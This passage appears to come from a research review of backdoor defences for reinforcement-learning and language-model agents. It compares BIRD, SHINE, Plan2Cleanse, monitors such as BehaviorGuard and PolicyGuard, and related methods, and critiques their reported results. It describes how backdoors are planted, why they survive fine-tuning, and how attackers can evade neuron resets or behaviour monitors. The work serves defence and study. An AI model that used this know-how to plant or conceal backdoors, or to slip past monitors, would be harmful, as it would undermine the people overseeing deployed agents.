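| BIRD | 298 | 8.0 | 142 | 140 | All | Not given in main text |
| SHINE | 22.33 | 16.40 | – | 2.5 | Random share | 2,000 steps |
| Plan2Cleanse | 22.93 | 16.25 | 21.46 | 21.46 | 20% | 550 steps |
| BehaviorGuard | 445.3 | 33.1 | 212.2 | 220.7 | Not given | 2,000 steps in timing test |

Provable Defense has the best triggered score in the Plan2Cleanse comparison. In BIRD's paper it gets about half BIRD's score, and in SHINE's it gets less than a tenth of SHINE's 28.63. The teams were all promoting other methods and had little reason to get the best out of this one. That can't fully explain the differences, since the Plan2Cleanse team had the same incentive and Provable Defense still came first.

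Different caps on episode length account for much of the difference in scale. Yuan and colleagues explain that their games stopped after 2,000 steps, while the original games ran to a natural end, so the original agents had time to score more. Oddly, their undefended agent scored about the same in 2,000 steps as the Plan2Cleanse agent did in 550. If SHINE's steps are frames and the agent acts on every fourth one, 2,000 steps would be 500 decisions and the two caps would be nearly equal, but neither paper confirms this.

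A cap on game length can also hide damage. Suppose a filtered agent plays well for 600 steps and then loses its last life, while the original agent would have played on for thousands. With a cap of 550 steps, their scores would be almost the same. So the filter could keep 94% of the clean score in Plan2Cleanse and only 48% in BIRD's experiments even if it worked equally well in both. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to run full games and also record the score at step 550.

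The poisoning rate, the share of steps with the trigger, mainly affects the score without a defence. The undefended agent kept 3% of its clean score in BIRD's experiments, where the trigger was on every step, and 71% in Plan2Cleanse's, where it was on 20% of steps. A high triggered score is less impressive in Plan2Cleanse because the defence has much less to repair.

The rate should matter much less to the filtered agent. If the projection removes the trigger completely, the agent receives the same filtered frame with or without the trigger. The near-equal scores of 142 and 140 reported in BIRD fit this well. Complete removal could also explain why Provable Defense has exactly the same mean and standard deviation with and without triggers in Plan2Cleanse. If Plan2Cleanse used the same random seeds for both conditions, the filtered agent would have played identical games. This wouldn't explain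 the BIRD defence's identical scores in the same table, because BIRD doesn't filter observations.

BIRD's main experiments used an untargeted attack, in which the trigger makes the agent act at random, while SHINE's used a targeted attack, in which the trigger forces a particular action. The type of attack can greatly change an agent's score before any defence is applied. Yu and colleagues' undefended Breakout agent scored 33.1 under a strong targeted attack and 212.5 under an untargeted one.

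The filter lowered the scores of BIRD's agents by 52% in clean games, where no trigger appeared. Neither the type of attack nor the poisoning rate directly explains this drop. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that the filter distorts some clean frames, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their main text also doesn't give the number of clean samples or the number of directions kept.

**Clean samples and tuning.** Too few samples or a badly chosen $d$ could cause that kind of damage, and Bharti and colleagues showed that the choice of $d$ changes the score. But a small sample doesn't necessarily mean a low score, since the 12,000 steps in Plan2Cleanse came with the smallest loss in clean games. Without the sample counts for BIRD and SHINE, the effect of sample size can't be separated from that of episode length or the agent itself.

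SHINE's result is the hardest to explain. The same agent scored 16.40 with no defence, so the cap can't be why it scored only 2.5 with the filter. Yuan and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings, gave the defence a clean environment, tried several thresholds for choosing the directions and reported the best result. Poor tuning of $d$ is therefore less likely to be the cause, though still possible. The filter may have had too few clean samples, or the code may have expected pixel values on a different scale. Yuan and colleagues don't report a score from clean games, which would have shown whether the filter was ruining ordinary play.

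BehaviorGuard's scores for Provable Defense may not come from a new experiment. In the three games that BehaviorGuard and BIRD both cover, the two papers report that Provable Defense keeps the same fraction of the clean score and recovers the same fraction of the loss that the trigger causes. The next table applies BIRD's fractions to BehaviorGuard's undefended scores.

| Game | Clean, calculated | Clean, published | Triggered, calculated | Triggered, published |
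|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 212.2 | 212.2 | 220.7 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 281.8 | 281.8 | 429.0 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 901.5 | 901.5 | 825.1 | 825.1 |

For Breakout, the calculation is $445.3 \times 142/298$ in the clean game and $33.1 + (445.3 - 33.1) \times (140 - 8)/(298 - 8)$ with the trigger. New games with different agents would be very unlikely to match all six figures this closely. Yu and colleagues describe the table as averages over 1,000 rounds and don't mention rescaling earlier results. Unless they can explain the match, their scores shouldn't count as independent confirmation that Provable Defense halves the agent's score in Breakout.

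## BIRD and SHINE: fine-tuning with and without a clean environment

Provable Defense leaves the backdoor in the agent's weights and is meant to stop the trigger from reaching it. BIRD and SHINE retrain the agent so that the trigger no longer works. BIRD does this in a clean environment before deployment, while SHINE uses games that the attacker has already tampered with. Both begin by recovering the trigger, because further training in a clean environment does little to remove a backdoor.

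### Why clean practice leaves the backdoor in place

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning as a baseline for BIRD. In Breakout, extra training in a clean environment raised the agents' average score with the trigger present from 8.0 to 10.6. The same agents scored 298 without the trigger, so the training recovered less than 1% of the loss. The best recovery across nine attack scenarios was about 7%, in a sumo contest between humanoids.

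The reason lies in how training changes the weights. A standard method follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\eta(\pi_\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the expected return, $\rho$ describes which states the agent visits, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the agent's usual play in state $s$. The update makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely in the states that the agent visits. In a clean environment, none of those states contains the trigger, so the agent never loses reward for its triggered behaviour. That behaviour can change only as a side effect of other learning.

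Fine-tuning can still have large side effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on 1,000 normal episodes, the ant's triggered win rate in Run to Goal rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, closing 58% of the gap to its untriggered rate. In sumo, the gain closed 67% of the gap. Chen, Guo and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning in the same two games, and the win rates moved by only about one percentage point. They averaged over five agents per game, while Wang and colleagues appear to have tuned one, so the effect may vary a lot between agents, and a defender can't rely on it.

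Longer training doesn't solve the problem. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors that force a particular action, then fine-tuned two of the backdoored agents. The one that swings up a two-part arm (Acrobot) trained for another 1 million steps, and the one that balances a pendulum trained for another 5 million. The trigger gradually became less effective, but neither backdoor disappeared.

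Even that gradual decline may overstate the effect of clean training. One of the Acrobot triggers in UNIDOOR sets the cosine of the first joint's angle to 1, the same value it has when the upper part of the arm hangs straight down. Normal play can therefore include states that resemble the triggered one. The paper doesn't specify which triggers the fine-tuning test used.

Ma and colleagues also tried "super-fine-tuning", which repeatedly changes the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to remove the backdoor. The trigger lost effectiveness faster at first than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they report in the appendix that the overall reduction was smaller. The agent's normal performance collapsed and didn't recover.

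*When the World Lies* (2026) measures a similar trade-off for backdoors in world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond and that developers can use to train an agent. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the backdoored model produced agents that scored 952.1 without the trigger and 16.9 with it. At a rate 30 times higher, the scores were 647.8 and 669.5, so the trigger no longer did any harm, but the score without it was about a third lower. The high rate did more damage to a model with no backdoor, where the score was 155.7, compared with 957.1 at the low rate. With less clean data, the high rate ruined both models.

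### BIRD: finding the trigger through the value network

Many reinforcement learning agents come with a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually pays the agent a very high reward for obeying the trigger. The value network learns from those false rewards, so it overestimates what the agent will earn when the trigger is present. BIRD uses this error to find the trigger:

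1. **Recover a trigger.** The defender runs the agent in a clean environment and searches for a change to the screen, $\Delta$, that maximises

$$\sum_s \rho^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q^\pi(s+\Delta,a),$$

where $\rho^\pi(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ and $Q^\pi$ is the value network's estimate. Penalties steer the search towards small, compact patches.

2. **Test it.** The defender uses BIRD's reward test, described earlier, to decide whether the agent is backdoored.

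3. **Reset neurons.** The defender feeds the patch to the agent, finds the 10 to 30 neurons with the highest activation, and sets their weights to zero.

4. **Retrain.** The whole network trains in the clean environment, with the recovered patch added periodically and the real reward in force. The objective is

$$\max_\phi\; \eta(\pi_\phi,\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)\le\varepsilon_1 ,$$

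where $\eta(\pi_\phi,\Delta)$ is the return with the patch present and $\pi'$ is the original agent. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. BIRD applies this limit on clean states to preserve ordinary play.

The next table gives BIRD's results in seven of the nine scenarios, with the trigger present at every step. The first four rows are Atari scores and the others are winning rates.

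| Game | Clean, no defence | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, BIRD | Clean, BIRD | Triggered loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | 269 | 320 | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 543 | 529 | 89% |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 12,694 | 13,389 | 94% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 1,686 | 1,741 | 98% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 83% |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 79% |
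| Run to Goal, ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 43.1% | 44.2% | 76% |

BIRD recovers at least three-quarters of the lost performance in every game. Clean performance drops most in Space Invaders, where the score falls by 13%, and in Run to Goal, where the winning rate falls by 11% of its original value.

The Breakout result is much better than the one in the Plan2Cleanse comparison, where BIRD recovered 55% of the loss and lowered the clean score by 13%. BIRD had a budget of about 50,000 steps in that comparison. A larger budget in the original experiments could explain part of the difference, but the main text of the BIRD paper doesn't give the number of steps used.

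The neuron resets matter because the recovered patch is rarely an exact copy of the real trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that an agent retrained against the recovered patch alone learned to ignore that patch but often still responded to the real trigger. They also found that the two patches strongly activated many of the same neurons. Resetting those neurons can therefore damage the real backdoor even when the recovered patch is only approximate.

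Without the resets, the triggered win rate fell from 46.7% to 29.5% in You-Shall-Not-Pass and from 90.7% to 6.7% in a cooperative StarCraft task. The Qbert entry is 0.0%, presumably meaning a score of zero, compared with 12,694 for the full method. An undefended agent scored 150, so retraining without resets may have made the Qbert agent worse.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with language-model agents. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then removes it in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. In some cases the attacker's backdoor disappeared, in others it survived fully or partly, and in others its trigger began to produce the harmless response. These four outcomes occurred at comparable rates.

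BIRD's ablation doesn't show that the resets have to target the right neurons. Resetting the same number of random neurons before retraining would test that. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose the number of neurons to reset for each agent by looking at the first few rounds of retraining, so BIRD's step count should include any trial runs used to choose it.

An attacker can try to keep the resets from removing the backdoor by training the agent to avoid neurons with very high activation. Against this attack in Space Invaders, BIRD raised the triggered score from 170 to 512, recovering 83% of the loss. The trigger was also less damaging than the standard one, which left the undefended agent with a score of 19. A backdoor trained with a higher poisoning rate was harder to remove. The repaired agent scored 428 with the trigger when the attacker had poisoned 40% of training states, compared with 543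 at 10%.

Relying on the value network is a more basic weakness. The agent doesn't need this network to play, so a supplier can leave it out or attach a harmless one that never learned from the false rewards. Chen, Guo and colleagues discuss both cases in their supplement, but their main results assume that the defender has the matching network.

### SHINE: learning from lost games

SHINE starts with recordings from the operating environment, where the attacker may already have shown the trigger. Yuan and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

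1. **Collect games.** The defender runs the agent and records its observations, actions and total reward in each game. The recordings must include games that it lost or in which it earned very little.

2. **Find the critical moments.** A separate model learns to predict the final reward from the whole recording, and assigns a weight to each time step. In failed games, the steps with the highest weights are the likeliest to contain the trigger.

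3. **Find the critical pixels.** At those steps, SHINE hides as much of the screen as it can while keeping the agent's action the same. The pixels that it can't hide are the ones driving the action. Averaging them over the selected steps gives a picture of the trigger.

4. **Retrain.** The agent plays on in the operating environment. SHINE compares each screen with the recovered trigger and sorts it as triggered or clean. It then raises the return while limiting how far the agent's behaviour can change, both on average over all states and on average over those judged clean.

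SHINE needs to find the critical moments before it searches for important pixels. When Yuan and colleagues skipped that step in Pong and searched every state, the retrained agent scored 0.109 with triggers present, compared with 0.728 for the full method.

The next table compares SHINE with direct retraining, which skips the search for a trigger, in four more games. It reports scores for Space Invaders and winning rates for the others.

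| Game | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, direct | Triggered, SHINE | Clean, no defence | Clean, direct | Clean, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 108.3 | 639.0 | 832.9 | 685.3 | 723.2 | 835.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

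Direct retraining recovered 92% of the loss in Space Invaders, whereas plain fine-tuning in a clean environment recovered less than 1% in BIRD's tests of that game. The agents and attacks differ, but the contrast fits the gradient-based explanation. Once triggered states appear in training and the real reward penalises bad actions there, even an ordinary algorithm can unlearn much of the backdoor. Direct retraining isn't reliable, though. It recovered only 6% of the loss in Pong and lowered the clean win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 11 points.

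Some of SHINE's improvement probably comes from ordinary learning. In Space Invaders, the repaired agent scores 22% higher without triggers than the backdoored agent did, and almost exactly matches a benign agent's score of 836.4. The backdoored agent seems to have been a weaker player, and the extra training let it catch up.

A more serious problem with the Breakout result is that the trigger patch appears to have hurt a benign agent about as much as the backdoored one. In Yuan and colleagues' tests in the operating environment, the benign agent's score fell by 29% when triggers were present, from 27.50 to 19.50, and the backdoored agent's fell by 27%, from 22.33 to 16.40. The patch may have acted as a visual distraction, or the table may contain an error. In Pong, the benign agent was unaffected.

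With triggers present, SHINE raised the backdoored agent's Breakout score by 12.2 points and the benign agent's by 5.5. Up to 45% of the backdoored agent's gain could therefore come from better play or from getting used to the patch, so Pong is the better test of whether SHINE removes a backdoor.

SHINE normally used recordings of 100 failed and 900 successful games. The test with 200 recordings used 20 failures and 180 successes. This barely lowered the Pong score with triggers, and the score without triggers fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. But the undefended agent averaged −0.010 with triggers, so if each game was a single point, it lost about half of them. Collecting 180 wins would then take about 360 games, not 200. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at one failure for every nine successes.

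In another test, the attacker showed the trigger at every step. SHINE had no clean states to compare against, so it made substitutes by masking the recovered trigger. The repaired agents did better with the trigger than in the main experiment, scoring 0.805 in Pong and 30.26 in Breakout. But the clean Breakout score fell from 25.35 to 20.38, 9% below the original agent's 22.33. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the substitutes. The clean Pong score fell much less, from 0.734 to 0.705.

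SHINE comes with a proof that its limit on behavioural change protects clean performance:

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)| \le C \max_{s}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big) .$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the retrained agent and $C$ is a constant. The bound depends on the largest change in any clean state, but the algorithm limits only the average change, so the agent could still change a lot in a few important states.

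Loosening the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the Pong score with triggers, from 0.728 to 0.714, but cut the clean score from 0.734 to 0.333. A defender with access only to the operating environment would see only the scores with triggers. To detect the damage to ordinary play, they would need a clean environment or at least some games known to be free of triggers.

### What a "clean data" column leaves out

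Plan2Cleanse's table of defences marks clean data as "Required" for BIRD and "Not Required" for SHINE. Both labels are fair, but on their own they make SHINE look less demanding. SHINE does not need the clean environment that BIRD requires, but it does need triggered data, which BIRD does not.

A defence can also need both. *TMT* (2026) describes one for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It runs a clean and a triggered copy of the same task side by side, with the same actions in each. A frozen copy of the original policy $\pi$ supplies the right action from the clean image $o$, and the new policy $\pi_\psi$ learns to produce that action from both $o$ and the triggered image $\tilde o$. With $u$ as the instruction, training minimises the average of

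$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2 .$$

This needs no reward signal, but the defender must be able to produce the trigger on demand.

| Defence | Clean environment | Triggered data | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Needed | Not needed | Before deployment |
| BIRD | Needed, plus the value network | Not needed | Before deployment |
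| SHINE | Not needed | Needed, including failed games | After an attack |
| TMT | Needed | Needed, paired with clean images | Once the defender can reproduce the trigger |

Yuan and colleagues argue that a clean environment for an agent is much harder to build than a clean test set for an image classifier. For a self-driving car, the defender would have to simulate roads and traffic. Most users would need a specialist company to do that, and attackers could also use the simulator once the company released it.

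The cost is a real obstacle, but the point about attackers is weaker, because access to a simulator doesn't let an attacker alter a defender's private copy. An attacker would also have little reason to show the trigger during a safety test, since that could reveal the backdoor. Many test environments may be clean simply because nobody attacks them.

If the trigger did appear during BIRD's retraining, it could do harm, because BIRD would treat those states as clean and try to preserve the agent's behaviour in them, including its response to the trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

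The main objection to SHINE is that someone has to suffer an attack first. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a "postmortem" defence, but argue that it can prevent further damage after as few as 20 failures. That many failures would be harmless if they were lost points in Pong, but disastrous if they were car crashes. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can also save the trigger for that occasion, so SHINE would have nothing to learn from until the damage was done.

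Retraining adds to the exposure because SHINE's algorithm trains the agent in the operating environment, where it can fail again. The defender could instead add the recovered trigger to a simulator, which would be safer but would bring back the need to build one.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how harmful a failure would be and whether a simulator exists. BIRD suits a warehouse robot with a good simulator, provided the supplier hands over the value network. SHINE makes more sense for a system that can tolerate some failures and is too complicated to simulate, such as an agent that recommends products on a website.

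### Seventeen hours of computing

On one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, SHINE took an average of 12 hours to find the trigger and another 5 to retrain the agent. The search took 10 to 12 hours for every patch shape and size that Yuan and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse took 12 hours to search for a trigger and FeatureRE took 15, and both also needed 5 hours of retraining.

About 70% of SHINE's running time therefore goes into analysing recordings, which requires no new environment steps, so a comparison based only on steps would leave out this time. Chen, Guo and colleagues report that Provable Defense took at least twice as long as BIRD on average, but they give no hours for either in their main text.

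Planning compares much better with BIRD when measured in time instead of steps. The planner uses more steps than BIRD after only 83 decisions. At the speed of the phone-network simulator in Plan2Cleanse, however, a Breakout search would take about 0.3 seconds, so the planner could replan roughly 200,000 decisions in 17 hours, enough for more than 1,700 full episodes under attack. This time estimate is very rough because it mixes different hardware and assumes a simulator speed that nobody measured in Atari, but a faster emulator would favour the planner even more.

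Yuan and colleagues consider 17 hours reasonable because it is within the normal range for training an agent in a benchmark environment. But the defender could use that time to train a new agent instead. For an Atari game, this may well be the better option, and it would be a useful baseline. The case for repair is stronger when the original agent took weeks to train or when the buyer lacks the expertise to train one.

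### A baseline that others could not reproduce

SHINE was the natural fine-tuning method to compare with Plan2Cleanse, since neither needs a clean environment. Plan2Cleanse leaves it out because SHINE's published results couldn't be reproduced, even after tuning of the official code and correspondence with SHINE's first author.

In Breakout, their undefended agent scored about the same as the SHINE paper's, with and without triggers, but in Pong their agent had a perfect clean score of 1.000, compared with 0.680 in the SHINE paper. They also planted their backdoors with SleeperNets, a newer method than the TrojDRL attack that Yuan and colleagues used, and ended Breakout games after 550 steps instead of 2,000.

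The failure could mean that SHINE's published results are hard to reproduce in general, or that SHINE works against TrojDRL but not against SleeperNets. It could also be due to a poor choice of settings, since the clean Pong score depended heavily on the limit on behavioural change. The team don't report the scores they got, so readers can't tell whether SHINE fell slightly short or did nothing.

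Researchers in this position should first run the official code on the original attack. For SHINE, that is TrojDRL on a Pong agent with a 3×3 patch, and the score to match is 0.728. If they can't match it, the problem lies in the code, the settings or the published result. If they can, they can switch to SleeperNets and then change the episode length to see which change breaks the defence.

Whatever the outcome, the paper should print the score it obtained beside the published one, label it as a failed reproduction and list the settings and random seeds it tried. It shouldn't rank the baseline on that score. Without SHINE, the Atari results can support a claim that planning is competitive with BIRD, but not that it is competitive with fine-tuning when no clean environment is available. A bad number can unfairly damage a rival's reputation, which is a reason to leave it out, but a clear label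 reduces that risk. The score of 2.5 that Yuan and colleagues obtained for Provable Defense in Breakout shows the risk. They attribute their generally low scores to the 2,000-step cap on games, but the same agent scored 16.40 with no defence.

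## Monitors and planners: the clean runs and simulators that "no retraining" leaves out

A defence that leaves the agent's weights unchanged avoids the hours of retraining that BIRD and SHINE take, but it needs other preparation, which can take as much work. A monitor needs recordings of clean games to learn how the agent behaves when nothing is wrong. A planner needs a copy of the environment in which to try out moves.

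### Measuring drift from an average

BehaviorGuard, the monitor built by Yu and colleagues, uses only the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. In a single-agent game it works like this:

1. The defender runs clean games and records the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$, along with its standard deviation $\sigma_k$.
2. During deployment, the monitor gives every step a drift score,

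$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2 ,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

3. A step counts as abnormal if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from the clean games. Five abnormal steps in a row raise the alarm.
4. While the alarm lasts, the monitor replaces the agent's action with a reference action about half of the time, at random. The reference for step $t$ is the most common action at step $t$ of the clean games.

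Suppose an agent's probability of moving left averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the probability jumps to 0.9, that action alone adds 4.5 to the score. Because the average covers whole games, the jump adds the same amount whether the agent is chasing the ball or responding to a trigger.

The five-step rule is meant to tell these cases apart. About 5% of clean steps are abnormal by construction. If steps were independent, five abnormal steps in a row would occur about once in 3.2 million steps, but neighbouring steps are alike, so the true rate must be higher.

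The same rule lets brief attacks through. If a trigger appeared at random on 20% of steps, as in the Breakout tests of Plan2Cleanse, and only triggered steps were abnormal, only about one 550-step episode in eight would contain five abnormal steps in a row. BehaviorGuard might therefore do very little in that comparison, even if it handles a patch that stays on the screen well.

In Yu and colleagues' own tests with the trigger present, the monitor raised the Breakout score from 33.1 to 517.8, more than the 445.3 that the undefended agent scored without the trigger. It raised the Seaquest score from 141.2 to 1,656.1, almost the normal level. Clean scores didn't fall in any of the four Atari games.

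It's hard to see how the reference actions could achieve this. The ball may be on the left at step 300 of one Breakout game and on the right at step 300 of another, so the most common action at that step is weak evidence of the right move. The games may have been so similar that the monitor was replaying parts of a recorded game, although the clean scores had a standard deviation of 125, so the games can't all have been alike. Playing the reference actions without the agent would show how much of the score comes from the recording.

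The published comparison with fine-tuning doesn't help much either, because SHINE's scores, like Provable Defense's, appear to be rescaled from older ones. SHINE's original Breakout scores were 25.35 without the trigger and 28.63 with it, for an agent that began at 22.33. Multiplying them by $445.3/22.33$ gives 505.5 and 570.9, exactly the scores that Yu and colleagues report. SHINE's 53-point lead over BehaviorGuard under attack therefore probably doesn't come from a head-to-head test.

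In the robot contests, a move is a set of continuous numbers, so there is no list of actions with a probability for each. Yu and colleagues report good results in three such contests, but they name continuous actions as future work and don't explain how they computed the drift score there.

### Whose clean runs?

Calibrating BehaviorGuard took 1,000 clean episodes. The team allowed up to 2 million environment steps for this, the same limit as for BIRD's work before deployment. Avoiding retraining therefore saved no environment steps, although calibration took only about a quarter of the time.

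Yu and colleagues don't say whether those episodes come from the suspect agent or from a separate agent known to be clean. Their description of the defender suggests the suspect agent, because a defender who has only the downloaded policy and lacks the resources to retrain it would have no way to get a second, trustworthy agent. They also warn that the monitor may need recalibrating when the policy is updated, which makes sense if the averages describe that particular policy.

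But the paper also claims that a backdoored agent drifts "even in the absence of triggers", and supports this by comparing clean policies with backdoored ones. A defender couldn't detect such drift using averages from the suspect agent, because the agent's ordinary play would match them. About 5% of its steps would be abnormal whether or not it had a backdoor.

The most likely reading is that the monitor can catch a trigger in action using the suspect agent's own clean runs, but judging an agent that never sees a trigger requires a clean agent for comparison. The second use is far more demanding. Kiourti and colleagues trained their Atari agents on 80 million states, 40 times the calibration budget, and a user who could train an agent on that scale would hardly need the downloaded one. The monitor could also mistake a difference in playing style between two clean agents for a backdoor.

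### Flagging unfamiliar steps

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, looks for combinations of situation and action that are unlike anything in a set of clean games. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, which grows with distance from the examples the model was fitted to.

1. The defender collects 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each.
2. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of a game, turns each step into a list of numbers. The Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists.
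3. During deployment, the network needs a complete game, but the future hasn't happened yet. PolicyGuard joins the real game so far to the endings of stored clean games, which gives it many possible versions of the whole.
4. It computes the uncertainty at the current step in each version, averages the middle half of the results and flags the step if the average is high.

For a step $x$, the uncertainty is

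$$U(x) = k(x,x) - k_{xZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zx} + v(x) .$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two steps are, and $Z$ is a small set of points that summarise the clean games. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data. The second is the reduction due to similar clean steps, and $v(x)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the fitted values at the summary points.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than clean ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the summary points, which is most of what a defender would want to know. The proof also infers that the second term must shrink when every similarity in $k_{xZ}$ shrinks, which isn't true in general because $K_{ZZ}^{-1}$ can have negative entries. For both reasons, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

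The next table gives average AUROC for learned backdoors and for ones hard-coded as an "if" statement.

| Detector | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, learned | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

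STRIP works best against learned patches but does no better than chance against hard-coded ones. PolicyGuard works about equally well in all four cases, presumably because it examines the agent's behaviour, not how the backdoor produces it.

An AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate a user would face. Guo and Huang report that rate for a newer attack, Q-Incept. In Breakout, PolicyGuard caught 79.6% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Missing a fifth of triggered steps may not matter much, since they found that an Atari agent needs at least seven bad moves in a row to fail.

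The false alarms would matter more if each one started a search. A 550-step Breakout episode with no attack would have about 53 false alarms, and at 600 simulator steps per search, the searches would take about 32,000 steps. A planner that used PolicyGuard as its alarm would pass BIRD's 50,000 steps during its second clean game. PolicyGuard's 20,000 clean episodes could also take up to 4 million steps, enough for 6,667 searches.

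Here too, it is unclear whose games the model learns from. Guo and Huang describe fitting it to the suspect agent's own clean runs, but in the experiments the training data came from different agents than the ones tested. If a model fitted to one agent works on another, the result is stronger than Guo and Huang claim, and a defender could buy the model already trained. If the training data came from several other agents, the defender would need those agents as well.

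PolicyGuard only raises an alarm, so Guo and Huang suggest following it with a safe default action or another defence. They acknowledge that a clean environment may be hard to obtain, but call access to one a standard assumption and cite SHINE as an example. SHINE's designers, however, set out to avoid that assumption.

A further test used an attacker who knows about the monitor and makes the bad moves look normal. At poisoning rates up to 40%, the backdoor did not work. Above that, it worked, but the agent's ordinary play got much worse and its uncertainty rose well above normal. Random noise in the observations was a bigger problem, which matters for robots with imperfect sensors. Detection fell sharply once the noise passed a magnitude of 0.2.

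### Watching the neurons

Vyas and colleagues look inside the network. In their grid game, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, which makes the agent walk into the lava.

One detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without triggers and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It flags an episode if too many neurons leave their ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

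That version was the best of 720 combinations of nine sets of ranges and 80 limits on how many neurons could stray outside them. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose the best combination this way. They could pick a limit that gives few false alarms in clean games, but they wouldn't know how many triggers it misses. Vyas and colleagues also don't explain how they chose 64 of the network's 256 neurons. If they picked the ones that reacted most strongly to the trigger, the detector relied on triggered data after all.

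The test covers one backdoored agent in one game, and the method needs access to the network's internals. It is attractive because comparing 64 numbers with fixed limits takes almost no time. Vyas and colleagues suggest using the alarm to hand control to a person, such as the driver of a car. The detector would then have to work from the first few steps on which the trigger is visible, because a flag at the end of an episode would come too late.

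### Learning from labelled agents

A defender can also train a detector on other agents, as Acharya, Zhou and colleagues do in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, their method computes a Jacobian for each of a set of clean observations. The Jacobian is a table of how much each action preference and the predicted value would change if each input changed slightly. A neural network then classifies the agent from these tables and from how spread out its action probabilities are.

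The classifier learns from a set of agents already labelled as clean or backdoored. Acharya and colleagues used benchmarks from the TrojAI programme, which, according to Vyas and colleagues, supply 300 models for training and testing. If each model took 60 million frames to train, as Vyas and colleagues' own agents did in a similar game, training all 300 would take 18 billion frames. Vyas and colleagues consider this impractical for most users.

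The objection is weaker if one classifier works for many agents. Acharya and colleagues report that theirs remained effective in new environments and on modified network designs. A laboratory could then train it once and share it, and each user would only need to supply some clean observations. It is still unclear how far the classifier transfers, since success on variations of a lava game wouldn't show that it works on a robot or a phone network.

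Defending an agent built on a language model uses extra model calls and tokens instead of environment steps. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a monitor that uses the suspect model to check itself. After each step, the model checks whether its action matches its written reasoning. When the task is over, it reconstructs the user's instruction from that reasoning and compares the result with the real one. In one database task, ReAgent cut an attack's success rate to 4%, while the rate stayed above 90% with the rival defences. A task of $n$ steps needs about $n + 2$ extra calls, and long tasks use more tokens because the reconstruction includes the reasoning from every step. ReAgent also needs examples for each type of task, some of them from genuine agent runs. The final check may come too late if the agent has already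 deleted data.

### A simulator can supply clean data

Chen and colleagues list clean data as "Not Required" for Plan2Cleanse. This is correct in that the defender doesn't have to supply clean recordings. But the planner needs a simulator that leaves the trigger out; otherwise the suspect agent would misbehave in the rollouts too. In two-player contests, the planner replaces the real opponent with a default one, which mustn't perform the trigger either.

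Any game that the agent plays in such a simulator is a clean run, so a defender who can use the planner can also collect the clean data that BIRD, Provable Defense or a monitor requires. A defender who can collect clean data can't always use the planner, however. An enclosed test track may provide clean runs, but it can't be rewound to the moment before a crash, as the planner would require.

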